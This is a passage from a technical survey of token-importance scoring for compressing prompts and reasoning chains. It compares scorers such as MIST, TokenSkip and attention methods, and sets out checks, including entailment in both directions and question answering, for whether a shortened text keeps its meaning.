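The two rules seem to contribute more to this result than the gradients do. Without the rules, accuracy fell to 88.5 percent. With the rules and LLMLingua's scores instead of gradients, accuracy was 89.1 percent at the same speed. The order was the same on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The full method scored 29.3 percent, the rules with LLMLingua 28.8 percent, and gradients alone 28.0 percent. These differences are small, but they give no reason to expect the gradient norm to score tokens well by itself.

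### MIST

MIST, which Zhao, He and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, measures the necessity and sufficiency of a token's internal vectors. With *x* for the question, *c* for the chain, *a* for the correct answer and *h<sub>i</sub>* for the vectors of token *i*,

$$\text{necessity}_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c \text{ with } h_i \text{ set to } 0)$$

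$$\text{sufficiency}_i = \log p(a \mid x, h_i \text{ inserted}) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

The sufficiency test gives the model only the question and replaces its vector at the last position with *h<sub>i</sub>*. If the answer becomes much more likely, *h<sub>i</sub>* carries much of the information needed to produce it.

Measuring these effects exactly would require two extra runs per token, so MIST uses first-order estimates at each layer *l*, in the same way that gradient times input estimates removal:

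$$\hat\phi_i^{(l)} = \nabla_{h_i^{(l)}} \log p(a \mid x, c) \cdot h_i^{(l)} \qquad\qquad \hat\psi_i^{(l)} = \nabla_{h_{\text{last}}^{(l)}} \log p(a \mid x) \cdot \bigl(h_i^{(l)} - h_{\text{last}}^{(l)}\bigr)$$

Each estimate takes one backward pass, however long the chain is. Because the necessity estimate multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, it can rank tokens differently from a gradient norm. MIST adds up each estimate across layers, giving more weight to layers that push the model toward the answer. It then puts the two totals on a common scale and combines them, weighting necessity 60 percent and sufficiency 40 percent. When choosing half the tokens in GSM8K chains, the estimates agreed with the exact measurements on 81 percent of them for necessity and 76 percent for sufficiency, where chance would give 50 percent.

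Necessity and sufficiency were almost unrelated over 100 MATH chains with Qwen2.5 1.5B, with an average rank correlation of −0.07. The top 30 percent of tokens on one measure included 28 percent of the top tokens on the other, about what chance would produce. In a chain that calculated $4 × 30 = $120, the numbers scored higher on necessity, while words about buying and spending, currency symbols and the equals sign scored higher on sufficiency.

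Both measures helped in pruning. On MATH-500 with Llama 3.1 8B, using sufficiency alone instead of both measures lowered accuracy from 45.0 to 37.5 percent at a 50 percent retention rate. Using necessity alone lowered it from 49.6 to 46.2 percent at an 80 percent retention rate.

The vector at "=" may already contain the numbers before it, so its high sufficiency score alone is not a reason to keep the symbol. The student's accuracy is the evidence that the scores also work for deleting text.

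### The scorers compared

The MIST comparison used the same chains and training procedure for every scorer. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a model trained on full chains, averaged over retention rates from 50 to 90 percent. The figures in parentheses show how much shorter the trained models' outputs became.

| | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | MATH-500, Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B |
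|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4% (21.3%) | −1.3% (13.4%) | +5.3% (9.3%) | +1.2% (10.6%) |
| TokenSkip | −4.3% (20.0%) | −2.1% (10.4%) | −4.1% (10.2%) | −2.3% (13.8%) |
| Gradient norm | −11.9% (8.9%) | −9.2% (14.8%) | −6.6% (3.9%) | −3.8% (7.2%) |
| Surprisal | −29.2% (17.6%) | −39.5% (25.6%) | −14.1% (8.5%) | −14.1% (11.1%) |
| Attention rollout | −35.1% (21.4%) | −28.8% (22.5%) | −4.2% (0.0%) | −2.6% (8.0%) |
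| H2O | −45.2% (22.0%) | −32.6% (23.0%) | −6.7% (4.7%) | −6.6% (10.0%) |

The paper describes the changes as relative in one place and as percentage points in another. For a model that solves half the problems, a relative gain of 1.2 percent is 0.6 percentage points, or about three problems in MATH-500. The losses on GSM8K are large under either interpretation.

The methods kept the same share of tokens in training but shortened the output by different amounts. The test prompts specified an average cut of 30 percent, but the largest actual cut was 25.6 percent. Comparing accuracy alone is therefore sometimes misleading. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 1.5B, rollout and TokenSkip lost about the same accuracy, but TokenSkip shortened the output by a tenth and rollout didn't shorten it at all. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B, the gradient norm lost 11.9 percent in accuracy while saving less than half as many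 tokens as MIST. That test used only the score, taken near the last layer, without GoGI-Skip's two rules.

On GSM8K, the attention and surprisal scorers probably failed because they deleted numbers. When each method kept half the tokens in chains from Qwen2.5 1.5B, MIST kept 75 percent of the numbers, surprisal 33 percent and rollout 22 percent. Random deletion would have kept about half, so surprisal and rollout were both worse than chance at preserving numbers, which are the hardest part of a calculation to reconstruct.

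The same scorers did much less damage on MATH-500. The cause could be the problems or the models, because no model in the table appears on both datasets. Attention was also competitive outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen2.5 1.5B, H2O lost 3.5 percent and shortened the output by 12.7 percent, while TokenSkip lost 4.3 percent and made the output slightly longer. MIST again had the smallest loss, at 2.8 percent. The comparison didn't include greedy pruning, so we have no direct evidence on whether MIST's two backward passes can match greedy pruning's thousands of trial deletions.

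### Why attention predicts deletions but prunes badly

Singh and Hakkani-Tür's small network predicted the effects of deletion from attention weights with a correlation of 0.88, yet H2O, which adds up attention weights, did worst on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B. The main difference is probably that the network learned from measured deletions how to combine the attention weights of different heads, as AT2 does with its coefficients. For Llama 3.1 8B, the network's input was 1,024 numbers per token, one for each head.

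Treating all heads equally can rank a less useful token above the number that matters, as in the football example. If a head attends mostly to tokens that can be cut from the chain, a fitted model can lower a token's score for getting that head's attention, which a plain sum can't do.

The scores also use attention from different positions. The network's input was the average attention from all later tokens. In MIST's comparison, H2O and rollout counted only attention from the answer, which the model can often copy from the end of the chain. An early number may receive little of that attention even if every later step depended on it. Rollout traces this indirect dependence, but it averages the heads and ignores the value vectors. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's version of H2O summed the attention from all later positions instead of averaging it, which favors early tokens. Both versions of H2O did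 poorly on GSM8K, so the choice of positions alone doesn't explain the failure.

H2O was also originally designed for a different purpose, dropping tokens from the cache. Singh and Hakkani-Tür point out that a token dropped this way may leave information in other tokens' stored vectors, which a token deleted from a training chain can't do.

Attention may be more reliable for choosing whole steps. *ThoughtFold* (2026) scores each reasoning step by averaging the attention its tokens receive from the answer at a single layer. Because each step is kept or cut whole, a line break can't be kept in place of a number from the same step. The paper describes the score as a practical proxy, without assuming that attention captures every dependency in the reasoning, and reports that the exact choice of layer matters little.

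Singh and Hakkani-Tür suggest using predictions from attention to reduce the number of trial deletions. They didn't train a student model on chains pruned that way. The network making the predictions would have to stay accurate as the chain shrinks, because each deletion changes the importance of the remaining tokens.

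## Checking that the meaning survived

A shortened text keeps its meaning if a reader can still learn everything that mattered in the original, including the answers to questions nobody has asked yet. This is much harder to achieve than keeping a model's answer to a test question the same, and checking that answer can't show whether other important information was lost.

### Nonsense that keeps the answer

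Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated the difference with input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word and rescores the rest, as long as the model's answer stays the same. They scored words by gradient times input, which selected the same words as trying every deletion. They also tracked several candidate deletions at once to find shorter texts.

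In one example, Nikola Tesla had, according to the passage, used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Questions about passages and questions about images both shrank to 2.3 words on average. Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. On questions about passages, people scored 81 percent with the full question and 32 percent with the reduced one. On questions about images, accuracy fell from 76 to 41 percent. When people compared the reduced texts with randomly shortened ones of the same length, they preferred each about half the time.

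In another example, a passage stated where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practiced, and the question asked about the Broncos. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, so it was removed first. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9.

The low score was accurate, because the model really did depend very little on "Broncos". A faithfulness test would therefore count it in the method's favor. The fault lay in the model, which should have needed the word. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since training had never taught the models to be unsure about fragments. They fine-tuned the models to maximize

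$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\bigr)$$

where *f* gives the model's probabilities, *x* is an ordinary input with answer *y*, and *x̃* is a reduced input. *H* is the entropy, which is highest when the model considers all answers equally likely, and λ sets how much this second goal counts. After fine-tuning, reduced questions about passages kept 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and accuracy on full questions was unchanged. Reduced questions about images, however, still kept only 2.9 words.

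#### Newer models

Newer models also produce the same outputs after large cuts to the prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) removed 61 percent of the tokens from ordinary text prompts, on average, without changing how the model continued them. Function words and punctuation were the easiest to remove. Shuffling the remaining tokens, however, produced almost entirely different continuations.

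*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) shortened a prompt that teaches a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. It used delta debugging, a method programmers use to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. The method splits the text into pieces, tries keeping only one piece or deleting one, and moves to smaller pieces when no cut works. A cut counted as successful if the model still produced the same formulas for two test cases on both of two runs.

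Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, this removed an average of 65 percent of the characters in the worked examples, ranging from 38 percent for Mistral Small to 87 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The models mostly needed the labels and formulas, not the prose. In one case, the shortening also removed the instruction not to add explanations. The formulas for the two test cases stayed the same without that instruction, but it could matter for the next request.

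The words left in these prompts formed a readable skeleton, unlike the single word "did". PromptQuine's results with Llama 3 8B showed that nonsense prompts still work on some newer models. But the models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is unclear how confident the strongest current models would be on text that people can't interpret. A chat model can also ask what the user means, whereas Feng and colleagues' model had to pick an answer from the passage.

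### Words that influence without informing

A word can also change a model's output while giving a reader almost no information. Jiang and colleagues looked for this phantom context influence in the reasoning of two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 3 models. They deleted earlier words one at a time and checked whether the most likely next word changed.

In one response, Qwen3.5 4B had just written "While they are not a". The most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4 percent, followed by "significant", at 12.1 percent. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5 percent and made "significant" the most likely. The two probabilities were already close, so a modest change was enough to reverse their order.

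The researchers then asked each model whether deleting the word would change its prediction. For words whose deletion had changed the prediction, the Qwen models wrongly answered no 31.3 to 79.7 percent of the time and the Gemma models 10.7 to 46.4 percent, depending on the model and dataset. Larger models were not consistently better at recognizing these words. Asking a model which words affect its prediction is therefore an unreliable way to decide what to cut.

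A model's wrong answer about a word's influence doesn't show that the word is uninformative, so three of the paper's authors also rated 150 influential words that Qwen3.5 4B had called irrelevant. They judged 87 percent of them superfluous to the reasoning step. Each word received only one rating, so we can't tell how well the raters agreed. The sample also left out influential words that the model hadn't called irrelevant, so the superfluous share among all influential words could be much lower.

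#### Suppressing one word

Jiang and colleagues used these findings to improve answers. Their method ranks the prompt's words by their influence on the whole response, then prompts the model to label each one relevant or irrelevant, starting with the most influential. It zeroes the stored key and value of the first word labeled irrelevant and generates the response again.

On grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B from 72.3 to 81.2 percent, and that 8.9-point gain was the largest in the study. Averaged over five datasets, the same model gained 3.9 points and the other three models gained 1.1 to 1.5. The math gain fell to 5.5 points when the researchers sampled responses at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

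Influence alone was a poor guide to which word to suppress. Zeroing the most influential word, whether or not the model had labeled it irrelevant, lowered accuracy on the math problems to 44.2 percent, probably because that word was often a number the calculation needed. Suppressing even a word labeled irrelevant changed the final answer on 23 percent of the problems where the method intervened. It corrected 13.5 percent of the answers and spoiled 4.6 percent, and the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

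Jiang and colleagues say the gains don't prove the suppressed words are irrelevant to the meaning. Zeroing a word's key and value isn't the same as deleting the word. The model's instructions for judging prompt words also included the claim that words like "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and the researchers didn't test a neutral version. They don't claim that the results extend to closed models, whose caches they couldn't edit.

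The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. The negations are a reason not to use this method to shorten text. Deleting "not" from a contract could reverse the meaning of a clause, even though a model may solve one problem better without the word.

Words with little meaning of their own may help a model process the rest of the text. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing every "the" had almost no effect on question answering, while removing "a" made the answers worse. The paper's speculative explanation is that models use the positions of such words to store intermediate results. If so, that would be a reason to keep "a" in a prompt, even though a person wouldn't miss it.

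### What shortened prompts lost

Deleting tokens can remove a detail the task depends on while leaving the text recognizable. *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* tested this with LLaDA 8B, a model that fills in a blank response over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. LLMLingua-2 cut 250 math problems to about half their length, and accuracy fell from 52.0 to 25.6 percent.

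The researchers also had LLaDA reconstruct the full problems from the shortened ones. The reconstructions had a BERTScore of 0.94 against the originals. BERTScore compares two texts by their token vectors and gives identical texts a score of 1. But when LLaDA solved the reconstructed problems, only 35.2 percent of its answers matched its answers to the originals.

The paper attributes the failures mainly to missing information rather than invented content. The reconstructions scored 0.944 for how well their content matched the original and 0.929 for how well they covered it. That gap is small, but the explanation is plausible because LLMLingua-2 only deletes text. The study didn't run a matched test on an ordinary model, so it doesn't show that diffusion models are more vulnerable. LLMLingua-2 also roughly halved the math accuracy of Llama 3 70B in Raiyan and colleagues' experiments.

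#### Missing instructions

Cutting a prompt can also make the response much longer. In *Compression Method Matters*, Johnson (2026) kept only the first 30 percent of the words in programming and math prompts. Prompts from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, begin with general instructions and state the task later. One was cut to "Write a Python function to solve", which left out both the task and the instruction to provide only code.

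DeepSeek's average response to the MBPP prompts grew from 18 to 1,020 tokens, about 56 times as long. Most responses reached the 1,024-token limit, so the increase would have been larger without it. Shortening the prompts removed about 21 input tokens per prompt but added about 1,000 output tokens, each of which takes more computation than an input token. On HumanEval, whose prompts start with the name and inputs of the function to write, responses grew only fivefold. GPT-4o mini's responses grew much less, to 1.9 times their original length on average across three datasets.

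Johnson cut off the end of each prompt without scoring any tokens. A good scoring method might have kept the instructions, so the experiment shows what happens when they are lost but doesn't measure how often importance scores would remove them. The result is still a reason to measure output length as well as input length.

#### Unsupported and missing facts

Some programs write a summary instead of deleting text, and so can introduce false statements. Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EFFCOMP*, checked for this with entailment, which means that one text must be true if another is. They asked three language models whether the original documents for 7,405 questions entailed the shortened versions. The table shows how often each model said they didn't:

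| | EffComp (copies sentences) | CompAct (writes summaries) | Recomp-Abstractive (writes summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14% | 19% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| Average | 25% | 34% | 53% |

EffComp's figure should be close to zero, because it copies sentences word for word. Many of those verdicts must be errors by the checking models. Some could reflect a real problem, though, since a copied sentence can lose its context. One EffComp excerpt begins "He is most well-known on screen" without saying who he is. The three programs rank in the same order with every checking model, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

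This check detects only content that the original doesn't support, so a shortened text can pass it while leaving out everything important. When the answer to a question was the director of *The Mask*, CompAct's output described another film, *The Shadow*. That description could be accurate and still not help answer the question.

*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for omissions by checking whether the shortened text entails each required fact from the original. Its 4,102 cases include facts that hold only under a stated condition, names that could refer to two different people or things, and views that appear in only one sentence. Many cases use fictional names so that a model can't fill the gaps from memory.

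Gemma 4 31B preserved every required fact in 66.8 percent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 61.6 percent. All four programs built specifically for compression scored below 10 percent. The measure is strict because one missing fact fails the whole case. If a text has four required facts and each survives 90 percent of the time independently, all four survive only 66 percent of the time. The texts also shrank to between about a tenth and a thirtieth of their length, so milder cuts would probably lose fewer facts.

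### What similarity scores miss

A common shortcut is to turn each of the two texts into a single vector, called an embedding, and measure the cosine of the angle between the vectors. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), this mainly measures whether the texts share a topic and largely ignores negation.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98, so the pair with opposite meanings scored higher than the pair with nearly the same meaning.

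Numbers cause similar problems. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that 19 of 24 embedding models compared numbers more by their written form than by their value. Such a model might rate 100 as closer to 1,000 than to 99. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that the shortened text kept the correct deadline, dose or price.

Comparing the model's responses instead of the prompts doesn't solve this. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) searched for short prompts whose responses resembled the original response. One original prompt asked for an explanation of photosynthesis for tenth-grade students, including the role of stomata (pores in leaves) and the effects of deforestation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search ended with "Photosynthesis in 5 steps", less than 5 percent of the original length.

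The response to this prompt had a BERTScore of 0.889 against the original response. An earlier version of the prompt, which still mentioned the students, simple language and real-world disruptions, had scored 0.882, so the search removed all three requirements without lowering the score. The difference means little, because adding a period to the final prompt changed its score to 0.880. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can miss nuances and that a prompt which reproduces one response may fail when the task changes slightly.

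### A checking procedure

These failures suggest six checks for a shortened text:

1. Before cutting, list every fact in the original as a separate statement, with its numbers, conditions and exceptions.
2. Check entailment in both directions. The original should support everything in the short version, and the short version should support every statement on the list.
3. Ask a question about each statement and have a model answer from the short version alone. Allow "not stated" as an answer.
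4. Run several different tasks on both versions, such as a summary, a calculation and a decision. Compare the answers and their lengths.
5. Repeat the questions and tasks with a model from another family.
6. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original to read the short version and explain what it says.

Suppose a hotel's terms include the sentence "Please note that guests may not cancel within 48 hours of arrival, except when the hotel has changed their room." The list contains three statements: guests may not cancel during a certain period, that period is the last 48 hours before arrival, and guests may cancel even then if the hotel has changed their room.

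A harmless cut gives "Guests may not cancel within 48 hours of arrival, except when hotel changed room." The table compares this version with three others that each lose something more:

| Also deleted | Original supports it | It supports the whole list | May a guest who falls ill cancel on the day of arrival? | What period does the rule cover? | May a guest cancel that day if the hotel changed the room? |
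|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Last 48 hours | Yes |
| "not" | No | No | Yes | Last 48 hours | No |
| "48" | Yes | No | No | Not stated | Yes |
| The exception | No | No | No | Last 48 hours | No |

A developer who tested only the question about illness would notice the missing "not", but the other two damaged versions give the same answer as the original, so "48" and the exception would look unimportant. The version without "48" also passes an entailment check from the original to the short text, because everything it says is true. To find the missing number, the developer would have to run the check in the other direction or ask a question about the period.

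Protecting certain words in advance prevents some of these errors. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that deletes common words by fixed rules but always keeps "not", "no", "never" and question words. But the standard list it uses to choose which words to delete contains "if", "until" and "only", and deleting one of those can change a rule in the text just as much.

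#### What each check misses

An entailment check is only as reliable as the model that performs it, and the results for EffComp's copied sentences show that the error rate can be high. The hotel rule without its exception is hard to check because every remaining word comes from the original. An unreliable checker could accept it, even though the shortened rule forbids cancellations that the original allows. One way to measure the error rate is to include some unchanged texts and some with deliberate mistakes. Checking one statement at a time makes it easier to see which fact is missing.

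Questions test only the facts on the list, so anything else can disappear unnoticed. A question can also give the answer away. For example, "Does the 48-hour limit apply to this guest?" includes the number that was cut. A model may also answer from general knowledge, so it helps to ask the questions without any text first and replace those it already answers correctly.

Using several tasks helps because some tolerate much larger losses than others. When LLMLingua-2 cut prompts in half, LLaDA's summaries of news texts stayed similar (BERTScore 0.94), but its math accuracy fell by half. No set of tasks covers every later use of a text, though. Comparing outputs can also miss deletions whose effects cancel out, as with "not" and "good" in the earlier example of a single attention head.

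Testing a short prompt on a second model can show that it works only because of the first model's quirks. Alfageeh and colleagues found that some models produced short prompts that also worked for others, and that some models could interpret most of the short prompts made with other models. A second model that is good at interpreting fragments may therefore accept text that people can't follow. Two models may also fill a gap with the same guess. If "48" is missing, both might fill in the 24-hour limit that many hotels use.

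A human reader can notice that a question no longer says which team it is about. People in effect did this when they failed to answer Feng and colleagues' reduced questions. The reader should be new to the text, because someone who knows the original may fill in missing details without noticing. Large collections take too long to read in full, so people may have to check a random sample along with the passages that contain numbers, negations or exceptions. Readers also can't predict how a model will react to a cut, even of an "and" or an "a" that few people would miss, so the shortened text still has to be tested on the model that will use it.
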